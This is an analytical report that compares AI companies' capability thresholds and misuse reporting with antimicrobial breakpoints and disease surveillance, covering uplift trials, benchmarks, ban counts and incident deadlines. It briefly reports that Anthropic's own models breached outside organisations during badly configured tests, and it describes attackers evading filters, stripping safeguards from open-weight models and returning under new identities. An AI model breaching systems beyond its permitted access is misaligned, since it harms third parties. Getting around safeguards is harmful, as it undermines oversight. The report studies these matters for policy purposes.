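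The intermediate results are more informative because more people succeeded. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore suggests a modest benefit, though its results are also consistent with no benefit or a doubling of the chance of success.

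Whether this result meets the thresholds depends on how one reads "meaningful" help. A 1.4-fold gain on ordinary tasks might count, while an unchanged rate of completing the whole series might not, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a number that would settle the question. The result is some evidence that the precautionary classifications of 2025 were stricter than the models required. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable and whose users have had more practice. Real attackers would also differ from volunteers in motivation, time and willingness to break rules.

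Benchmarks give results faster but measure the outcome less directly. DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with the US government's AI testing centre, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Experts wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically answered about 50 percent of the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67 percent. Even when models recognised that a question had a dangerous use, they usually answered it. The researchers expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such relationship.

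A test of 600 questions is precise enough to separate these models, since the standard error at 67 percent is only about 2 points. But the test has no breakpoint, because nobody has shown that a model at 67 percent gives a novice more practical help than one at 50 percent, or at which score the help becomes dangerous. EUCAST would enter "IE", for insufficient evidence, in its breakpoint table. DualChem could still become useful for setting thresholds if a trial like the one on novices included several models with different scores, so that researchers could see whether people succeed more often with higher-scoring models.

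### Versions, doses and consultation

Like standards bodies, AI companies publish numbered, dated versions of their policies, and Anthropic also lists the changes. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google DeepMind has issued four versions since May 2024, the latest without a press release.

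Revisions can affect classifications here too. Until May 2026, CB-2 concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic then revised it "to better track the threat model of concern", and the threshold now requires a model to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic regards the change as a clarification, not a substantive revision. A model that saves a competent team months of work but cannot replace its best scientist might have crossed the old threshold but would probably not cross the new one. The new wording may describe the danger better, but anyone comparing decisions from before and after May 2026 needs to know how the same model would be classified under both. Zürich's laboratory made this comparison for its bacteria by reclassifying a year of isolates with the old table.

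A company's assumptions about the user and the amount of effort are the closest equivalent to a breakpoint's stated dose. OpenAI specifies a version of the model that seldom refuses, run at its most capable settings with the best available software around it, and treats any single result as a lower bound on what users might achieve. Anthropic describes the well-resourced team in CB-2 as having millions of dollars and support from recent graduates of leading doctoral programmes. These descriptions are useful, but they do not include a token budget, a number of attempts or a list of tools, so a second evaluator trying to reproduce a company's classification would have to guess them. The joint tests by the government institutes showed how much the software around a model can affect results.

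The largest difference is public consultation, which EUCAST holds twice before it decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the trust, and the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. Google DeepMind's corporate governance bodies review its updates. OpenAI draws on outside experts, industry groups and the US government, but only those it invites. The EU was more open with its Code of Practice, publishing three drafts for comment.

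### One threshold or several

Much of the argument for common rules comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic wants governments to harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. Google DeepMind says its recommended security levels will be effective only if the whole field applies them. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI complains that it has to pause work and lose ground to competitors without knowing whether others follow comparable standards.

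Separate thresholds can also weaken one another. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that a competitor has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do and how well their developers guard them. If company A releases a model without safeguards because it falls below A's lenient threshold, but the model is High by company B's stricter threshold, B has grounds to relax its own protection. Breakpoints don't affect one another this way, since a lenient breakpoint in Boston gives Berlin no reason to adopt one.

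In late 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, which society could raise as safety methods improve. A company whose model was about to pass a limit would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. The limits would use a common scale based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other evaluations. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the limits.

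Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability (a geometric mean) that a model gives to each correct next token, so lower is better. If the average is 1/4, perplexity is 4. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexities are hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently, so two equally good models can have different perplexities on the same passage.

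| | Tokens in the passage | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3 | 4,096^(1/3) = 16 |
| Model 2 | 6 | 4,096^(1/6) = 4 |

Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. The evaluators would also need a common text that no model had seen in training. Pachocki also concedes the more serious point that perplexity misses the gains models make by reasoning step by step. These gains account for much of the recent improvement in mathematics and programming. InfoCom adds that OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

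The best argument for having several thresholds is that nobody yet knows which one is right. If every company used the same test, they would all miss any dangerous ability it failed to detect. With separate thresholds, one company's stricter definition can lead it to rate a model Critical, which gives other companies reason to look closely at their own models. A single early standard could also be too weak, because companies with weaker safeguards would resist a demanding one.

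These arguments support variety in tests more than variety in definitions. Companies could agree on what counts as help to a novice, a single baseline year and the effort evaluators must make, and still run different tests to decide whether a model meets the definition. CLSI and EUCAST likewise found it easier to harmonise methods than treatment decisions. A common definition of capability would still let each company or regulator require different safeguards for different kinds of release.

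### Safeguards and attackers

A breakpoint assumes a particular drug, dose and species, and it works because the patient's bacteria do not respond to the choice of breakpoint. The risk from an AI model also depends on things a capability threshold does not measure, above all the safeguards around the model and who wants to get past them.

In a hypothetical example, 200 people a year try to misuse each of two AI models. Model X is above a capability threshold, and its developer offers it only through the developer's own servers, with filters that stop 95 percent of the attempts. Model Y is below the threshold, and anyone can download its weights and remove the safeguards.

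| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 | 200 |
| Attempts that get past the safeguards | 10 | 200 |
| Added chance of success per attempt | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Expected additional successes per year | 0.04 | 0.2 |

The weaker model adds five times as much risk. If someone publishes a reliable way around X's filters, its figure rises twentyfold to 0.8 even though its capability is unchanged. This is why OpenAI assesses capability and safeguards in separate reports, and why Google DeepMind considers the scale of a release and the history of attempted misuse. Anthropic likewise asks developers for a strong argument that people who use or steal a model will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which is a claim about those people as well as the model.

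The example also assumes that attackers use the two models equally, when in fact they can choose. If a filter stops them on X and Y is good enough, they will move to Y, so better safeguards on X may shift some of the risk instead of removing it. Once a freely available model becomes as capable as X, X's filters protect against much less. Google DeepMind accounts for this when it lowers its estimate of the added risk because other public models are similarly capable and poorly guarded. That reasoning is correct for a single release, but if every company applies it, each release looks harmless compared with the others while the total risk grows.

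## Counts of AI misuse and incidents

Capability thresholds concern what people could do with a model. Evidence of what they have done comes from AI companies' reports on customers they have banned, public databases of news stories, and notices that companies must by law send to governments. These sources resemble routine hospital results, but no organisation collects them under common rules the way ECDC does with hospital results for EARS-Net.

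### The companies' own reports

Anthropic's latest report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026), describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers cyber operations, influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion), surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training one model on another's output). Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical. Earlier editions appeared in March, August and November 2025, so the gaps between editions have ranged from three to ten months.

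The cases in the report vary widely in size, so ranking the harm areas by cases, accounts or victims could give three different orders. The report has nine cases of surveillance and six of conventional weapons development, according to The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance*. In one surveillance case, two linked Iranian units used 16 accounts and claimed to have profiled 6,388 people. In the largest distillation case, operators whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

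Some cases may not be misuse. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* describes five cases Anthropic reported in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons, though the company could not assert that they intended harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the same difficulty, since much of what the company investigates, such as translating a text or building a website, is innocent or abusive depending on the context.

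Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year. The table combines Anthropic (2026) with two earlier editions, both Anthropic (2025).

| | July–December 2024 | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.1 million | 690,000 | 1.45 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 35,000 | 52,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 4.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |

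Anthropic's bans fell by more than a third and then doubled. The two older editions mention only violations of the usage policy, while the newest also lists breaches of the commercial and consumer terms and of the rules on which countries may use Claude. If Anthropic widened what it counts, part of the doubling comes from the new definition. More users or better detection could also explain it. The total doesn't measure dangerous behaviour, because a person who used Claude from an unsupported country counts the same as one who wrote malware.

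OpenAI has published misuse reports since early 2024. It counts networks, each a "cluster" of accounts that its investigators attribute to one campaign. By October 2025 it had disrupted more than 40 networks, according to *Evolution not revolution*. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) lists eight case studies in its contents. Some later reports are narrower. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers one campaign, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers two. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it had banned in the October cases, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

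Google's reports are the most regular. Google Threat Intelligence Group published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* on 16 November 2026, after editions in September, May and February 2026 and November 2025. In May, the group listed its sources as its own research, its Gemini models, and investigations by Mandiant, the Google subsidiary that companies hire after a breach. Google can therefore learn of attacks in which criminals used someone else's model. Mandiant's clients are also a selected group, since they noticed the breach and could pay for help.

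Microsoft publishes a yearly *Digital Defense Report* on cybercrime, which covers AI among many other subjects. It also publishes accounts of individual campaigns.

### Databases and legal duties

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which records events in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed someone. Anyone can submit a news story, and editors group stories about the same event under one number. The OECD runs a monitor that uses software to search the world's news and separates incidents, which led to harm, from hazards, which plausibly could have.

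Counts of AI misuse and incidents depend on what journalists notice. A chatbot's mistake at a famous company may lead to dozens of articles, while a pensioner who loses her savings to a scammer may never learn that a model wrote his messages. The counts can also rise because newspapers have hired more reporters to cover AI.

Legal reporting could fill some of these gaps because it does not depend on press coverage. The table compares the duties under the EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

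| | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving its model, including deaths, serious cybersecurity breaches and disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days after becoming aware, depending on the harm |
| California | "Critical safety incidents", most of which require death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
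| New York (from January 2027) | Safety incidents involving the most powerful models | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |

Under California's definition, a developer would normally not have to report a serious breach in which a hacker used its model to help steal a million customer records. Reports go to government offices and are largely confidential. California plans to publish anonymised summaries once a year starting in 2027, and outsiders have no count from this source until then.

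The table below sets all the sources side by side.

| Source | What counts as a case | Who detects it | Denominator | How often it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, case reports | An operation that it considers notable or novel | Automated safeguards and its own investigators | None | Irregularly |
| Anthropic, ban totals | A banned account | The same | None | Every six months |
| OpenAI | A network of accounts | Its own investigators | None | Irregularly |
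| Google | An attack, group or tool that it considers significant | Breach investigators, Gemini's monitoring and researchers | None | About once a quarter |
| Microsoft | A campaign or trend that it considers significant | Its own security staff and products | None for AI misuse | Yearly, plus single cases |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near-harm | The press and people who submit stories | None | Continuously |
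| OECD monitor | Harm or plausible hazard | The press | None | Continuously |
| Legal reports | An incident that meets the statute's definition | Mostly the developer | None | Within days, to governments |

A useful denominator would be the number of users or conversations a company monitored. OpenAI has come closest to publishing one. In 2025, it claimed that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. It also mentioned millions of scam checks a month. If that meant three million, and the ratio uses the same unit, scammers used ChatGPT at least a million times a month, and the 40 networks would be a tiny part of the whole. But both numbers come from internal signals that nobody outside OpenAI can check.

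### Two figures for cyber misuse

Hacking is the category most likely to have two comparable figures, because all the companies have written about it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Google's September edition, summarised in Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), has other kinds of numbers.

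| Publisher | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | 832 | Banned accounts with enough detail to analyse |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | More than 20 | Organisations that one Russian espionage group targeted |
| Google, September 2026 | More than 23,800 | Stolen passwords, keys and similar secrets on one server |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | More than 40 | Malicious networks of every kind, including scams and propaganda |

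No two rows use the same unit. Even Anthropic's own figures can't be combined into a rate. Dividing 832 by the 1.45 million bans of late 2025 gives about one in 1,700, but the 832 were chosen for their detail and cover a different period, and the 1.45 million include people banned only because of where they lived.

How much each company writes about hacking is no better a guide. Cyber operations take up 37 pages of Anthropic's 154-page September report, while OpenAI's February report had no case study under a heading about malware or intrusion. OpenAI had described people seeking help with malware only four months earlier, and the February omission reflects which cases it chose to write up.

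Google and Anthropic also describe how independently AI systems now carry out attacks, and their accounts can both be true because they use different definitions. On 8 September Google reported that it had not yet seen criminals use fully autonomous systems against real targets. Two days later Anthropic wrote that AI had directly executed or orchestrated a majority of the operations in its report, but that people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. An attack in which a person picks the victim and a model does the rest fits Anthropic's description but is not "fully autonomous" in Google's sense. Similarly, one laboratory standard may classify an isolate as resistant while another classifies it as intermediate.

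By 17 November, Google was describing attackers who find recently repaired software flaws and exploit them without human involvement, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. Criminals may have advanced that much in ten weeks, or Google may have investigated different victims or looked harder for this kind of attack. Neither edition gives the number of attacks examined, so the change in wording is weak evidence of a trend. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, stressed that attackers still mostly target known flaws, only faster and on a larger scale.

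Some of the same attacks probably appear in several reports. The Russian espionage group Anthropic reported matches one that others call Midnight Blizzard, and Microsoft had described one of that group's campaigns in July. Google found a Chinese-linked group that used Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex, so all three companies could have counted it. ECDC can remove a patient's repeat isolates because each record carries a patient code, but the AI companies have no common code for offenders, and Anthropic assigns its own labels.

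### What a rising share can mean

Guru and colleagues scored each of the 832 accounts from 0 to 100 on the offender's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. They added the components instead of multiplying them, so an account with working malware but no known victim still scores points. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second.

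They conclude that attackers are becoming more numerous and more dangerous, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. A hypothetical example shows how large that effect could be.

| | First half-year | Second half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Serious offenders on the platform | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Minor offenders on the platform | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Serious offenders whom staff document | 500 | 800 |
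| Minor offenders whom staff document | 1,000 | 600 |
| Serious share of documented offenders | 33% | 57% |

In this example, investigators spend more of their time on serious offenders, while the offenders themselves do not change. The rise may still be partly real, and Guru and colleagues point to more accounts asking for help inside networks they had already breached. The supporting figures are modest. Use of AI to find accounts within a breached network rose 8.9 percent, and use for phishing (messages that trick people into giving up access) fell 8.6 percent. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) presents this as a shift towards later stages of an attack. According to the longer study, the most common techniques hardly changed over the year. In both publications, two-thirds of the accounts used Claude for malware. Only 54 of the 832 accounts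 used it to move between computers within a network.

The claim that numbers are growing has less support, because a subset selected for its detail cannot show whether the whole population grew. WHO has the same problem when a country adds surveillance sites, but it knows how many infections the country tested.

Comparing companies is harder still. Suppose offenders run 100 operations a year on each of three companies' models. Company A detects and publishes 40, company B 10, and company C does not look for any. A reader who ranks them by published cases would put C first for safety and A last. A company that monitors well but publishes nothing would look as safe as C, because a missing report and a report of zero look the same in a table of counts.

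Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos, and attributes this to their safeguards. That is plausible, but Fable was available for at most the last three of the nine months its report covers, and fewer people had access to Mythos. To judge the safeguards, a reader would need the number of monitored conversations on each model and some idea of how often the monitoring misses an attack.

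### How long reports take

The public may learn of an incident late because nobody detected it at first, because the company investigated before reporting it, or because the company held the case for the next edition of its report. Four dated examples show how long it can take for an incident to become public.

| Event | When it happened | When the company reported it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June 2026 | 10 September 2026, to the government | 84 days |
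| Breaches of outside organisations by Anthropic's models during badly configured tests | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026, to the public | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Operations that Anthropic stopped in December 2025 | December 2025 or earlier | 10 September 2026, to the public | More than eight months |
| Iranian campaign that placed articles in real media outlets | From July 2025 | 8 October 2026, to the public | More than 14 months for the earliest articles |

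In the Medicare case, OpenAI learned of the access in August, 44 to 74 days into the 84-day period, and took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. If the EU Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches had applied, the report would have been late even if OpenAI had learned of the access on 31 August. Under a 15-day limit like California's, the report would have been on time only if OpenAI had learned of the access on or after 26 August.

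The legal deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident or determines that one has occurred. They don't limit the time before that, which was the longer part of the delay here. A company with poor monitoring could meet every deadline and still report months after the harm. Authorities could see such delays if companies reported the date of the event as well as the date of discovery, just as laboratories record when a blood sample was taken.

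The breaches by Anthropic's own models, which Anadolu Agency reported, involved no malicious customer, so they do not fit any of the seven areas in the September misuse report. A total of companies' misuse cases for 2026 would therefore omit them, while a database of AI incidents could include them.

Simple totals come out much faster than case reports because they need no investigation, but this also makes them less informative. Anthropic's ban figures for the second half of 2025 were online by 29 January 2026. ECDC's annual report takes much longer, but each of its figures has an agreed definition.

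### Suppliers, offenders and evidence that disappears

Unlike a hospital laboratory reporting on bacteria, an AI company sells the product whose misuse it reports. It therefore has reasons to omit embarrassing cases and to publicise those that make its investigators look vigilant. It may also use the same report to explain why its newer models are safer. Even if every reported case is accurate, the choice of cases can serve the company's interests.

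Offenders also try to avoid being counted. In one of the biology cases, a reseller gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days under new identities, according to Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell*. Counting accounts would miss most of the researchers and count the operator more than once. In another case, criminals used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks, so the misuse came through the victim's account.

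Some offenders exaggerate their success. The Russian operators in OpenAI's October report asked its models to find incidents they could claim credit for, even ones they had played no part in. OpenAI could not confirm all their claims, but it rated the campaign at the second-highest level of an impact scale because it had evidence that politicians in several countries had commented publicly as a result. That evidence came from outside the operators' reports, which makes the rating more credible.

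When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company monitors the use, so misuse is counted only if a victim, the police or a firm like Mandiant later finds traces of it. Since offenders can switch to such models, stricter monitoring at the big companies could lower the reported totals without reducing misuse. Some people may stay with commercial services because, as Google notes, access to strong models and computing power is expensive.

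Companies can rescan stored conversations with a better detector, much as the Brussels laboratory retested its frozen *E. coli*. But they delete records after a time, partly to protect users, and outsiders usually cannot see the records at all. Investigators also cannot rerun a crime to check how much the AI model contributed, the way a second laboratory can culture an isolate and dispute its MIC. The nearest substitute is evidence from an independent source, such as Microsoft's July account of the campaign that Anthropic described in September.

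### Common formats and the case against them

Companies already complete some standard forms. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that, for certain features of Claude, the company fills in quantitative and qualitative templates that EU regulation prescribes. The templates cover content moderation, so they would need new categories for hacking or weapons. In 2025, the OECD proposed a framework for AI incidents with 29 criteria, only seven of them mandatory. A short mandatory list makes it easier for small organisations to take part, but leaves many records without the details analysts need.

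MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, provides a shared vocabulary for cyber misuse. Guru and colleagues mapped all 13,873 observations in their study to it, but found no entry for an AI system that coordinates an attack by itself. A state-sponsored campaign that received their maximum score of 100 used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk offenders each used. Anthropic is discussing additions with MITRE and has given some results to Verizon for a yearly report on data breaches, which also includes evidence from other organisations.

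Shared codes for offenders would remove duplicates and help estimate how many offenders remain undetected. Suppose Google identifies 50 criminal groups that use AI, Anthropic identifies 40, and ten appear on both lists. Google's list contains a quarter of Anthropic's groups, so if the two companies found them independently, it probably contains about a quarter of all groups. The estimated total is 50 ÷ 0.25 = 200, of which the companies have found 80 between them. Epidemiologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate undetected cases of disease. In practice, companies share tips, which makes the lists overlap more and the estimate too low. The estimate would also miss groups that only use models neither company can observe.

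Privacy is the most serious objection. To detect misuse, a company has to inspect what its customers write, and a detailed public record could identify someone who has done nothing wrong. Anthropic withheld the names, institutions, countries and pathogens in its biology cases because the scientists may not have intended harm. That was reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking the cases or matching them with another company's. Investigators could exchange records confidentially to match them without publishing names, but this would require trust between competitors and rules on how long anyone may keep the data.

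Companies may also regard the number of users they monitor, and how often their detectors succeed, as trade secrets. Ranges would reveal less than exact figures and still allow a rough rate, which is better than none. If a company monitored between 100 and 200 million conversations and found 400 cases, the rate is between 2 and 4 per million.

The third worry, which has some basis, is that reports will teach criminals how others succeeded or how companies catch them. The Russian group Anthropic described used AI to rebuild its tools whenever security products detected them, and would presumably use a published description of Anthropic's detectors. But the objection applies much more to methods than to counts. A company could publish the number of cases, the period, the harm area, the source of detection and the relevant dates without describing any techniques.
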